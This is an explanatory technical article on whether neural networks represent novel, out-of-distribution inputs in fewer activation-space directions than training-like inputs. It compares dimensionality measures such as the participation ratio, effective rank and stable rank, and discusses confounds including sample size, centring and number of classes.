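# Do trained neural networks represent novel inputs in fewer directions than training-like inputs?

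## The question and the three claims it can mean

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using weights learned in training and produces a new list for the next layer. The list produced for a given input is the layer's activation for that input, and it can hold a few dozen numbers or many thousands. A list of *d* numbers is also a vector in *d*-dimensional space, so researchers can study the length and direction of activations and how a large set of them is arranged in that space.

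Training shapes the activations of the inputs in the training data. For example, a network that has learned to tell cats from trucks generally places the two in different regions of activation space. Training never acts directly on inputs unlike the training data, so how the network represents them is less obvious. One proposal is that networks represent these inputs in fewer directions than familiar ones. This can mean at least three things, and any one of them can be true of a network without the others.

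### Directions and features

A direction is a unit vector in activation space, a list of *d* numbers whose squares sum to one. The dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Every layer has infinitely many directions, and most don't correspond to any specific property. A direction counts as a feature direction only if there is evidence that the network encodes a property along it.

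Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) give an example of such evidence in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets. In the second layer, the representations of brackets at odd and even nesting depths had opposite signs along one direction. The model's errors were consistent with it using this direction to track whether depth was odd or even. At shallower depths, when it matched a bracket wrongly, it tended to pick a bracket two levels too high or too low, which has the same parity as the right one. Variation along the direction would not have been enough evidence on its own, because activations can also vary along directions that don't affect the output.

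### Training-like and novel inputs

A training-like input, called in-distribution in the literature, comes from the same distribution as the training data, whether or not it was in the training set. A novel input, usually called out-of-distribution (OOD), comes from a different distribution. In practice, researchers generally treat a network's own training and test samples as in-distribution and samples from other data sets as OOD, as *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes.

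For a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an upright 6 that was not in the training set is training-like, and a 6 turned on its side is novel. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) uses rotated 6s as novel inputs in this way. Friedman and colleagues trained models to predict the next character in functions from the programming language Java. For these models, a new Java function of the same kind is training-like, and a function in Go or PHP is novel.

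Inputs can be novel to different degrees. Corrupted versions of familiar images are among the least novel, such as the photographs of cars to which Kang and colleagues added increasing noise. Objects from classes absent from training are more novel, and these classes may be close to the known ones or far from them. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) grades new classes by their number of steps from the training classes in a tree of labels, and notes that networks tend to mistake the closest ones for familiar classes with high confidence. Random noise is the most novel. *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022) tested networks trained on MNIST with images whose pixel values came from ten different random distributions.

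These degrees do not form a single ranking. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) ranks noisy MNIST digits as less familiar to an MNIST network than clean characters from Omniglot, a different set of written characters, although the noisy images began as digits. Kang and colleagues use a computed score rather than ranking by eye. They train a small classifier to tell the evaluation data from the training data and take its average confidence as the score, which is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. This score allows rotation and noise to be compared, but it cannot rank two data sets that are both perfectly separable from the training data.

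Novelty is also hard to judge for large language models, because outsiders often do not know what the training data contained. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, therefore vary the difficulty of the input instead, using harder mathematics problems, longer contexts, extra wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, and passages that contradict what the model learned. Difficult inputs are probably often novel too, but a hard problem can be of a familiar type.

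### Principal component analysis on a cloud of points

Most of the evidence about directions comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which is easiest to understand in two dimensions. In *Introduction to Principal Components Analysis*, Francis and Wills apply it to two measurements of 22 quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. The measurements are the slope of each quasar's X-ray spectrum and the width of a hydrogen line in its light. They subtract the average from each measurement and divide by the standard deviation, which gives each measurement a variance of 1 and makes the total variance 2. The quasars form an elongated cloud when plotted.

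PCA first finds the direction along which the cloud varies most, its long axis, which is called the first principal component. This line also has the smallest sum of squared distances to the points of any line through the centre. Each point's distance from the centre is fixed, so by Pythagoras' theorem a greater distance along the line means a smaller distance from it. The second component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and in two dimensions there is only one perpendicular direction. For the quasars, the variances along the two components are 1.764 and 0.236, so the first explains 88.2% of the variance and the second 11.8%. If the two measurements had been uncorrelated, the cloud would have had no long axis and PCA would not have simplified the data.

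The procedure is the same for an activation space with hundreds of dimensions. The first direction is the one with the greatest variance, and each later direction has the greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the directions already chosen. The variances along these directions form the spectrum. A steep spectrum means that a few directions account for nearly all the variation, however many numbers each activation holds. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) illustrates this with three cameras filming a ball bouncing on a spring. Each moment yields six numbers, two per camera, but the ball moves along one line, so a single number is enough to describe its position. In a trained network, the leading principal components of the training data's activations at a layer span a space that can be called the training subspace. The analyst chooses how many components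 to include.

PCA assumes, as Shlens states, that directions of large variance hold the structure of interest. Its components depend on the inputs as well as the network, so running PCA on a different set of inputs to the same network gives different components. A study can therefore measure novel inputs along the training data's components or along their own, and the results may differ.

### Low overlap, low spread, high concentration

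The claim of low overlap concerns where a novel activation lies in relation to directions fixed beforehand. Write *h* for the activation and *V* for a matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, perpendicular to one another. The overlap is then

‖*V*ᵀ*h*‖² / ‖*h*‖²,

the share of the activation's squared length that falls in those directions. They may be the leading principal components of the training data. They may also be the directions to which the next layer's weight matrix responds most strongly, which is the version that Kang and colleagues measure. The claim is that this share is smaller for novel inputs than for training-like ones.

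Low spread is the claim that the activations of a collection of novel inputs vary over fewer directions than those of a comparable collection of training-like inputs. To measure the spread of the novel inputs, one runs PCA on their activations alone and finds how many directions they vary over. This measurement does not use the training subspace.

High single-input concentration means that the activation of a novel input is less evenly distributed than that of a training-like one. This claim concerns one activation at a time, and a single vector always lies along exactly one direction, so "fewer directions" makes sense here only relative to some fixed set of axes. Jin and colleagues use the coordinates in which the network stores the activation, and compute the share of its squared length that falls in, for example, the largest 10% of them. Where a network produces a matrix for one input,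 the singular values of that matrix can replace the coordinates.

Overlap and spread can both fall while concentration stays the same, as an example with four coordinates shows. Suppose the training activations have the form (*a*, −*a*, *b*, −*b*), where *a* and *b* are each +1 or −1, independently and equally often. They vary equally along two directions, (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2, which span the training subspace. Suppose every novel activation has the form (*c*, *c*, *c*, *c*), with *c* also +1 or −1. The novel activations all lie along one direction, perpendicular to both training directions, so their overlap is zero and their spread is one, compared with two for the training activations. Concentration is unchanged because every activation, training or novel, has its squared length distributed evenly over the four coordinates.

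Other novel sets in the same space each change only one property. Every activation in the table has the same length, and every set has a mean of zero. Within each set, the variances are equal along all the directions in use, so the spread is the number of those directions. Real spectra are uneven, so measuring their spread requires a formula.

| Set of activations | Overlap with training subspace | Spread | Share of squared length in the largest coordinate |
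|---|---|---|---|
| Training: (*a*, −*a*, *b*, −*b*) | 1 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Novel: (*c*, *c*, *c*, *c*) | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Novel, only overlap changes: (*a*, *a*, *b*, *b*) | 0 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Novel, only spread changes: (*c*, −*c*, *c*, −*c*) | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Novel, only concentration changes: (√2*c*, −√2*c*, 0, 0) or (0, 0, √2*c*, −√2*c*), equally often | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Novel: ±2 in one coordinate and 0 in the others, each coordinate equally often | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |

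In the last row, each activation is as concentrated as possible, yet the collection varies over every direction in the space. So a finding that unfamiliar inputs have "sparser" representations does not by itself imply that those representations vary in fewer directions.

Concentration also differs from the other two measures because it depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the whole space, including the training subspace, leaves overlap and spread unchanged. But a rotation can turn (*c*, *c*, *c*, *c*) into (2*c*, 0, 0, 0), which raises the concentration over coordinates from its lowest possible value to its highest.

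All three claims are independent of an activation's length. Halving every number in an activation leaves its overlap and concentration unchanged, and halving every activation in a collection leaves the spread unchanged. So we should treat reports that networks respond more weakly to novel inputs separately from reports about directions.

### Reasons to expect fewer directions, and more

The argument for fewer directions starts from what a network learns. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that a classifier learns to detect patterns that occurred in training, so an object of a new class contains fewer patterns that activate those detectors. They compare this to a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal lines. The kittens were afterwards virtually blind to contours in the other orientation.

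Novel inputs may occupy more directions than training-like inputs, because training compresses only the activations of the inputs it includes. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the first several principal components explain almost all the variance of the training data's final-layer activations. In the extreme form of this compression, called neural collapse, each class shrinks towards a point. Novel inputs may scatter over the directions that the training data leave nearly empty.

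These arguments do not strictly conflict. Dietterich and Guyer's argument is about the detectors that one image activates, so it applies to single-input concentration and length. The argument from compression is about overlap and spread.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A deployed classifier will eventually receive objects from classes that were not in its training data. Dietterich and Guyer give the examples of newly discovered species and of hover boards and electric unicycles on the road. A detector gives each input a novelty score, and which score works depends on where novel activations lie. If they extend outside the training subspace, the part of each activation outside that subspace should show that the input is novel. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that earlier researchers tried a score based on this part and found that, used alone, it separated novel from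 training-like inputs poorly.

If novel inputs mainly fail to activate familiar features, a detector should look for that absence. Dietterich and Guyer tested a score of this kind, the largest of the classifier's raw class scores, on networks trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, with the other four as novel. It ranked a random novel image as more novel than a random known one with probability 0.883, where 0.5 is chance. The probability was only 0.597 for the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from an activation to the nearest class average, scaled so that departures count for more in directions where the training data vary little. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* evaluates that method more favorably and attributes its effectiveness to those same low-variance directions. But it used photographs of house numbers and deliberately manipulated images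 as novel inputs, which is a different test from holding out classes of the same photo collection.

Relying on absence also has drawbacks. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects in a set of photographs to imitate partly hidden objects, detection fell from 0.671 to 0.540, barely above chance. They also expect detectors to miss a novel object if a familiar one is in the same picture. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) adds that such methods consistently miss anomalies whose novelty lies in features the network captures badly.

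In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that small weights cause part of the problem by suppressing features that do little to separate the known classes but would help separate known from unknown inputs. Their detector therefore uses the activation both before and after the final weights are applied, and removing either part made it perform worse. If they are right, low overlap with the next weight matrix would mean that information about novelty is present at one layer and largely lost at the next.

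### Interpreting a model on new data

Researchers often try to understand a model by studying only a few leading directions of its activations. Friedman and colleagues tested how accurate this simplification is on novel inputs. In their bracket models, they projected the vectors that determine which earlier positions the second layer draws on onto the four leading directions found in a sample of 1,000 training sequences. On bracket patterns that had occurred in training, the reduced model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the reduced model's predictions differed considerably from the original's.

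An explanation of the model based on those four directions would have predicted failures that did not occur. Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons. The new patterns may need directions that are absent from the training sample, in which case fitting the directions on novel data as well should help. Or the sample may contain the necessary features, but with so little variance that PCA ranks them too low to keep. Only the first explanation involves low overlap. Under the second, an interpretation could fail on new data even though the new inputs used no new directions.

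## How to count the directions a set of activations uses

Real activations vary a lot along a few directions and a little along many others, so the number of directions they use depends on the formula used to count them. The usual formulas can give different answers about which of two sets uses more directions.

The activations of a set of training-like inputs might have variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 along their principal components and none in any other direction. At the same layer, the activations of a set of novel inputs might have a variance of 6 along their first component and 0.5 along each of eight others. The total variance is 10 in both cases. The novel set has more than half its variance in one direction, but it varies in nine directions rather than four. Whether it counts as using fewer directions depends on how much weight a formula gives to small variances.

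### Covariance and spectrum

Put the activations of *n* inputs into a matrix *A*, one activation per row, and subtract from each column its average. The covariance matrix is then

*C* = *A*ᵀ*A* / *n*.

Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. An eigenvector of *C* is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) explains that the eigenvectors of *C* are the principal components and that each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. The eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are called the spectrum. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives its share of the variance, *p*ᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the training-like set, and 0.6 followed by eight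 shares of 0.05 for the novel set.

If the average activation is not subtracted, its distance from the origin counts as variation. Suppose the average of the training-like set lay along its first component at a squared distance of 30 from the origin. The uncentred spectrum would be (34, 3, 2, 1), with 85% of the total in one direction, although the inputs differ from each other exactly as before. Novel sets may be especially prone to this error. *Dimensionality-induced information loss of outliers in deep neural networks* (Uematsu, Haruki and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on other kinds of images, in which the activations for images of digits centre on a point away from the origin.

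Researchers must also choose which average to subtract. For their covariance matrices, Uematsu and colleagues subtract from each training activation the average of its class, which removes the differences between classes from the spectrum. Before that, they average each channel over all positions in the image, which also removes variation between positions within an image.

### Components needed for 90% of the variance

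The simplest count is the smallest number *k* of components for which

λ₁ + … + λₖ ≥ 0.9 Σλ.

For the training-like set, 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so three components are enough. The novel set needs seven components to reach 9, since 6 + (6 × 0.5) = 9. By this count, the novel set uses more than twice as many directions.

However, which set needs more components depends on the threshold. To reach 50% of the variance, the training-like set needs two components and the novel set only one. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) describes rules such as keeping 80% or 90% of the variance as simple and often arbitrary. The count also ignores how the variance is divided among the components it includes. The spectra (3, 3, 3, 1) and (8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4) both need three components for 90%, although the second has 80% of its variance along one direction.

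### Participation ratio

The participation ratio has no threshold. It is

(Σλ)² / Σλ² = 1 / Σ*p*².

*Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) uses the form on the right to measure the dimensionality of neural firing in rats. If *k* directions each have a share of 1/*k*, the squared shares sum to 1/*k*, so the ratio is *k*. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) notes that physicists use the same formula to measure how localised a wave is.

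*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the participation ratio as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. The rank of a matrix counts every nonzero eigenvalue equally, however small. If the training-like set also had a variance of 0.01 in a fifth direction, its rank would rise from 4 to 5, but its participation ratio only from 3.33 to 3.34.

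The participation ratio is 100/30 = 3.33 for the training-like set and 100/38 = 2.63 for the novel set. The novel set is now the narrower one because the formula squares the variances. Its eight small variances make up 40% of its total variance but contribute only 2 of the 38 in the denominator.

A participation ratio is therefore not the number of components needed to describe the data well. Chun and colleagues cite a finding that if one keeps as many leading components as the participation ratio, they typically explain 70–80% of the variance. That range is only a rough guide, since three components explain 90% of the variance in the training-like set and 70% in the novel set. The measured participation ratio also depends on how many inputs the researcher samples.

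### Entropy effective rank

The entropy effective rank treats the shares of variance as if they were probabilities. It is the exponential of their entropy,

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*).

With *k* equal shares, the entropy is ln *k*, so the effective rank is again *k*. The training-like set has an entropy of 1.28 and an effective rank of 3.60. The novel set is wider, with an entropy of 1.50 and an effective rank of 4.50. Its eight small shares each add 0.05 × ln 20 = 0.15 to the entropy, and together they contribute 1.20 of the 1.50.

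Because of this sensitivity, a little random noise in many directions raises the effective rank, even if the network doesn't use those directions. Del Giudice points out that all spectrum-based measures describe total variation without separating signal from noise. The problem is worse for measures that give small variances more weight.

Effective rank also depends on which matrix it is calculated from. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, define it for any matrix using the singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. The singular values of the covariance matrix are the variances themselves, which give the results above. The singular values of the centred activation matrix *A* are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the effective ranks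 rise to 3.88 for the training-like set and 7.88 for the novel set. Results from two studies are only comparable if both used the same kind of matrix.

### Stable rank

The choice of matrix matters for the stable rank too. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, define the stable rank of a matrix *M* as

‖*M*‖²_F / ‖*M*‖²₂.

The numerator, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squared singular values, and the denominator is the largest squared singular value. For the centred activation matrix, the squared singular values are *n* times the variances and the factor *n* cancels. For the covariance matrix, the singular values are the variances, and the formula squares them:

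stable rank of *A* = Σλ / λ₁

stable rank of *C* = Σλ² / λ₁²

The stable rank of the activation matrix is 10/4 = 2.5 for the training-like set and 10/6 = 1.67 for the novel set. The stable rank of the covariance matrix is 30/16 = 1.88 for the training-like set and 38/36 = 1.06 for the novel set. Ipsen and Saibaba prove that the stable rank of the covariance matrix is never larger than that of the activation matrix.

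The activation version uses only the total variance and the largest variance, so it would still be 1.67 if the novel set's remaining variance of 4 lay in one direction instead of eight. Del Giudice considers this measure too insensitive for most practical purposes.

The covariance version has a worse flaw, because it can fall when a set spreads over more directions. A set with the spectrum (5, 5) has a covariance stable rank of 2. If half the variance in the second direction moves to a third, the spectrum becomes (5, 2.5, 2.5) and the stable rank falls to 1.5. Uematsu and colleagues apply the stable rank to covariance matrices as well as to the network's weight matrices, so this flaw affects how to read their covariance results. A large drop in the covariance version is evidence that one direction has come to dominate, but small differences are hard to interpret.

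### Why the measures disagree

The table collects the results for the two sets.

| Measure | Training-like set | Novel set | Wider set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nonzero variances | 4 | 9 | Novel |
| Components for 90% of variance | 3 | 7 | Novel |
| Entropy effective rank (covariance matrix) | 3.60 | 4.50 | Novel |
| Participation ratio | 3.33 | 2.63 | Training-like |
| Stable rank of activation matrix | 2.50 | 1.67 | Training-like |
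| Stable rank of covariance matrix | 1.88 | 1.06 | Training-like |

Del Giudice shows that several of these measures belong to one family, derived from a generalised entropy named after Alfréd Rényi. In terms of the shares, the family is

*N*_q = (Σ *p*^q)^(1/(1−q)),

where a higher order *q* gives more weight to large shares. At *q* = 0 the formula counts the nonzero variances. As *q* approaches 1 it becomes the entropy effective rank, at *q* = 2 it is the participation ratio, and as *q* grows without limit it approaches the stable rank of the activation matrix. As *q* rises, the training-like set's value falls gradually from 4 to 2.5, because its variances are fairly even. The novel set's value falls from 9 to 1.67. The two are equal at an order of about 1.4, between the entropy effective rank and the participation ratio.

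The measures give different counts because they depend on different features of the variances. The participation ratio and the stable rank mainly reflect how much the largest variances dominate, while the entropy effective rank and the 90% count are more sensitive to how many small variances there are.

For the same reason, the participation ratio and the entropy effective rank can fall when a set gains one strong direction without losing any others. Without its leading direction, the novel set would have eight equal variances of 0.5, and both measures would be 8. Adding a ninth direction with a variance of 6 lowers them to 2.63 and 4.50. Ipsen and Saibaba give a similar example for the ratio of total to largest variance.

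Researchers can check whether the measures might disagree by plotting the cumulative share of variance against the number of components. If one set's curve is never below the other's, no measure in the Rényi family and no variance threshold will rank that set as the wider one. In the example the curves cross, because the first component accounts for 60% of the variance in the novel set and 40% in the other, while the first two together account for 65% and 70%. When the curves cross, researchers who claim that one set is narrower need to specify the measure. For general use, Del Giudice recommends the entropy effective rank, with the participation ratio as a more conservative estimate.

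### Intrinsic dimension

None of these measures detects curvature. Points spread evenly around a circle vary equally along two perpendicular directions, so their participation ratio is 2, but the angle alone is enough to locate each point. Points of the form (cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t*, …, cos 50*t*, sin 50*t*), with *t* spread evenly over a full turn, also lie on a single closed curve, but they have equal variance in 100 uncorrelated coordinates, so their participation ratio is 100.

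The intrinsic dimension counts the coordinates needed locally, which is 1 for both the circle and the longer curve. A common definition uses the amount of data in a small ball around a point. If the points lie on a line, halving the radius of the ball halves the amount of data inside it, and if they fill a flat surface, it leaves a quarter. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, write this as

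*d*(*x*) = lim log μ(*B*(*x*, *r*)) / log *r* as *r* → 0,

where *B*(*x*, *r*) is the ball of radius *r* around the point *x* and μ is the share of the distribution inside it.

Researchers cannot shrink the radius to zero with a finite sample, so they use the distances between neighbouring points. If *T*ᵢ is the distance from *x* to its *i*-th nearest neighbour, the maximum likelihood estimate from *k* neighbours is

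[ (1/(*k* − 1)) Σ ln(*T*ₖ / *T*ᵢ) ]⁻¹, summed over *i* = 1, …, *k* − 1.

The researcher then averages over all points. A popular version called TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours. If they are at distances 1 and 2 from a point, the formula gives 1/ln 2 = 1.44, and if they are at distances 1 and 1.2, it gives 5.48. The estimate is higher when the distances are closer because in a high-dimensional set a small increase in radius takes in many more points, so a point's nearest neighbours tend to be at similar distances. Schulte and Rügamer dispute whether such estimates follow the true dimension in neural networks.

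The spectra of the two example sets don't determine their intrinsic dimensions. These are 4 and 9 if the activations follow normal distributions, because a normal distribution fills every direction in which it varies, but both are 1 if each set lies along a curve. Intrinsic dimension doesn't depend on the sizes of the variances, so stretching a flat sheet of points until it is nearly a line leaves its intrinsic dimension at 2, while its participation ratio falls towards 1. Del Giudice notes that a spectrum-based measure can therefore be larger or smaller than the intrinsic dimension.

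"Intrinsic dimension" also has more than one meaning. Ipsen and Saibaba follow a convention in matrix theory and use it for the total variance divided by the largest variance. This is the stable rank of the activation matrix, and it does not involve neighbours or curvature.

### Rotation and rescaling

Rotating the activation space does not change spread. If *Q* is the rotation matrix, each activation *h* becomes *Qh* and the covariance matrix *C* becomes *QCQ*ᵀ. This rotates the eigenvectors but leaves the eigenvalues the same, so any measure that depends only on the eigenvalues is also unchanged. Ipsen and Saibaba prove this for the stable rank, and Roy and Vetterli prove it for the effective rank. Uniform rescaling has no effect either. For example, doubling every activation multiplies all the variances by four, and that factor cancels in the ratios.

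For example, suppose a set in two dimensions has a variance of 4 along the first axis, 1 along the second, and no correlation between them. Rotating it by 45° gives

| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of the two coordinates | 4 and 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Covariance between the coordinates | 0 | 1.5 |
| Spectrum | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Participation ratio of the spectrum | 1.47 | 1.47 |
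| Share of the activation (2, 0) in its largest coordinate | 100% | 50% |

The share in the last row is a measure of single-input concentration, so it changes with the axes.

Rescaling some directions more than others changes the spectrum-based measures. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying by a suitable invertible matrix can raise the stable rank to the ordinary rank or bring it arbitrarily close to 1. If a researcher divided the activations along each principal component by their standard deviation, all the nonzero variances would become 1. The training-like set would then have a participation ratio of 4 and the novel set 9, reversing their order.

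Researchers often do something similar when they divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before PCA. This can raise the count considerably. In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) studied networks that repeatedly update a grid of cells to maintain a picture of a gecko. They ran PCA on the grid states, each with 25,600 numbers, that a network passed through after it had settled. In one network, 12 components explained 95% of the variance before scaling and 35 after. In another, trained from a different random starting point, the number rose from 17 to 33.

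Del Giudice recommends standardising variables when their scales are arbitrary or not comparable, and leaves the choice to the researcher when differences in scale are meaningful. Comparing novel and training-like inputs also requires scaling both sets by the same factors. If each set is divided by its own standard deviations, the scaling itself can create or hide a difference in spread.

### Which inputs the components come from

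So far, each set's principal components have been computed from that set alone. Researchers can also use the training set's components, or fit components to both sets together. Kvalsund and Stovold used all three approaches to plot what happened after they disturbed their networks: the original components for large disturbances, pooled components for small ones, and separate components for the new patterns into which the networks settled.

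Components computed from the novel activations show how spread out those activations are. Components computed from the training activations show how much of the novel variation lies in directions familiar from training. Components computed from both sets pooled together describe the variation in the mixture.

We can show the difference with the example sets by specifying how their directions relate. In one arrangement, the novel set's leading direction is the training set's first component, three of its small directions are the training set's other components, and five lie outside those components. In another, the two sets share no directions. To compute the pooled components, we assume both sets have the same average and the same number of inputs.

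| | Four directions shared | No directions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio of the novel set, own components | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| Novel variance inside the training subspace | 75% | 0% |
| Participation ratio of the pooled set | 3.28 | 5.88 |

The novel set's spread is the same in both arrangements, because its own spectrum contains no information about the training set.

A novel set can also appear to use more directions than it does if we measure its variances along all the training set's components. A set's variances along any complete set of perpendicular directions are at least as even as those along its own components. In the rotation example, the two coordinate variances of 2.5 would give a participation ratio of 2 instead of 1.47. Using only the leading training components can cause the opposite error, because the count then omits any variation outside them.

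Overlap, as defined earlier, also differs from the share of variance inside the training subspace, because it uses the whole activation and not just its deviation from the average. Suppose that the four shared directions contain 75% of the novel variance, as before, but the average novel activation is 10 from the origin, perpendicular to the training subspace. The mean squared length of the novel activations is then 110, of which 7.5 lies in the training subspace. That is only 7% of the squared length, even though the subspace contains 75% of the variance.

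Pooled components also depend on the average of each set. If the two sets share no directions and their averages are 10 apart along a further direction, pooling adds a variance of 25 along the line between the averages. The pooled participation ratio then falls from 5.88 to 1.91, lower than for either set alone, and the leading pooled component mostly reflects the separation between the averages. The proportions of the mixture also matter. With 100 novel inputs among 10,000 training-like ones, the same separation would add a variance of only about 1, and the other pooled components would be close to those of the training-like set.

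## How a difference can arise without any effect of training

Suppose a researcher runs PCA on one layer of a trained network and finds a participation ratio of 40 for training-like inputs and 20 for novel ones. The novel set has less spread, but training may not be the cause. The two sets may differ in size, variety or number of classes, and a layer with random weights might show the same gap. Forgetting to subtract the mean can also produce a gap, and so can a few very large coordinates. Most of these problems concern spread, but large coordinates also affect single-input concentration.

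### Sample size

A small sample makes a set of activations look narrower than it is. The simplest case is a normal distribution with equal variance in all *d* directions, whose true participation ratio is *d*. With *n* samples, the measured value is about

*dn* / (*d* + *n*).

For *d* = 512, this gives 487 with 10,000 samples and 84 with 100. A researcher who compared 10,000 familiar images with 100 novel ones could therefore find a nearly sixfold difference even if the representations of both came from the same distribution.

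The bias comes from comparing inputs with themselves. For centred activations, the participation ratio equals the square of the average squared length, divided by the average of (*h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ)² over all pairs of inputs. These pairs include each input paired with itself, which gives a much larger dot product than two different inputs usually do. Self-pairs are 1% of all pairs in a sample of 100, but only 0.01% in a sample of 10,000. If all activations have about the same length, the result is

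1/measured ≈ 1/*n* + 1/true.

Chun and colleagues derive this relation with an extra term for experiments that record only some of the neurons. That term disappears for an artificial network, because researchers can read every coordinate.

The number of samples needed depends on the true participation ratio. If the true ratio is 20, then 100 samples give about 16.7 and 1,000 give 19.6. Equal sample sizes prevent the bias from creating a difference, but the bias can still shrink a real one. With 100 samples each, sets with true ratios of 200 and 50 would have measured ratios of about 67 and 33, so a fourfold difference would look twofold.

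Chun and colleagues correct the bias by averaging only over different inputs, with matching changes to the terms that subtract the average. On simulated data with a true dimension of 50, their corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. They also tested it on the language model Llama 3, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low. It still showed the overall rise and fall across layers, but not the finer differences between them.

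Sample size is harder to define for image networks. A convolutional layer produces a list of numbers for each position in an image, and *InTrain* (2026) counts every position as a separate sample. With a 7 × 7 grid, 100 images would give 4,900 samples. But positions in the same image tend to resemble each other, so the bias can be much larger than the formula gives for 4,900 independent samples. A comparison should therefore use the same number of images, as well as the same number of positions, for novel and training-like inputs.

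Estimates of intrinsic dimension from neighbouring points have a more serious problem. Schulte and Rügamer tested two common estimators on data of known dimension and found that the estimates fell further below the true dimension as it rose. They also prove that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, as nearly all common layers do. Yet the estimates increase through the early layers, both in image classifiers and in the three language models they examined. Their proof compares layers, so the estimates might still rank two data sets correctly at one layer. But a difference between data sets in these estimates is weak evidence unless another measure supports it.

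### Variety of the inputs

Handwritten digits are strokes on a plain background, and the pixels near the edges hardly change from one image to the next, whereas photographs can vary across the whole frame. A set of digits may therefore vary in fewer directions than a set of photographs before a network processes them. If a network trained on photographs represents digits in fewer directions, it may simply be preserving this difference.

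Noise, by contrast, spreads inputs over more directions. If a set of digit images, each with 784 pixels, varies equally in ten directions with a variance of 1 in each, adding independent noise with a variance of 0.1 to every pixel raises the participation ratio of the images from 10 to 394. Noise alone could therefore explain why the network's activations spread over more directions for noisy images.

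Researchers can check whether the difference is already present in the raw inputs by applying the same measure to them. They should compare the ratio between the novel and familiar sets at the input with the same ratio at the layer, because the values can change from input to layer. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025), for example, reports higher estimates of intrinsic dimension for learned representations of images than for the raw images.

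Another check is to train a second network on the digits and treat the photographs as novel. If digits have less spread in both networks, the likely cause is the digits themselves. If the novel set has less spread in each network, the low variety of digits can't explain both results.

It is better still to choose novel inputs that differ from the familiar ones in as few ways as possible. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) compares coherent text with shuffled text. Shuffling changes the word order but keeps the same words, so differences in vocabulary can't produce the gap.

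### Number of classes

In a layer that separates classes well, much of the variance lies between the class averages. The averages of *k* classes span at most *k* − 1 directions, so a set of inputs with fewer classes can occupy fewer directions even if its classes are no less varied.

For example, suppose two sets each have a total variance of 100. In both, the inputs within a class vary in ten directions with a variance of 1 each, and differences between equally spaced class averages account for the other 90. The familiar set has ten classes, so the 90 is split evenly across nine directions and the participation ratio is 11.0. The novel set has two classes, so all 90 lies in one direction and the ratio is 1.2.

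To avoid this, researchers should use the same number of classes in both sets and the same number of inputs per class. They should also repeat the comparison with several random selections of classes, because intrinsic dimension can vary by class. Schulte and Rügamer's estimates for several classes in ResNet-34, an image classifier, differed from one class to another.

Some novel inputs, such as random noise, have no classes. Researchers can compare them with one familiar class at a time or, as Uematsu and colleagues do, remove the class averages from the familiar activations.

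### Centring

Without centring, the average's distance from the origin counts as variation. If activations have a variance of 1 in each of ten directions, and their average lies along one of these directions at a squared distance of 90 from the origin, the first component accounts for 91% of the total variation and the participation ratio is 1.2. With centring, these figures are 10% and 10. If the novel set's average is further from the origin than the familiar set's, the uncentred measure can therefore differ between the sets even when both vary in the same way.

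To measure spread, researchers should subtract each set's average from its activations. Chun and colleagues point out that "centring" can also mean subtracting the average of each activation's coordinates from that activation, which generally gives a different dimension. Layer normalisation, a standard step in many language models, centres in this second way, but the average of its outputs across a set can still be far from the origin.

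### Outlier coordinates and tokens

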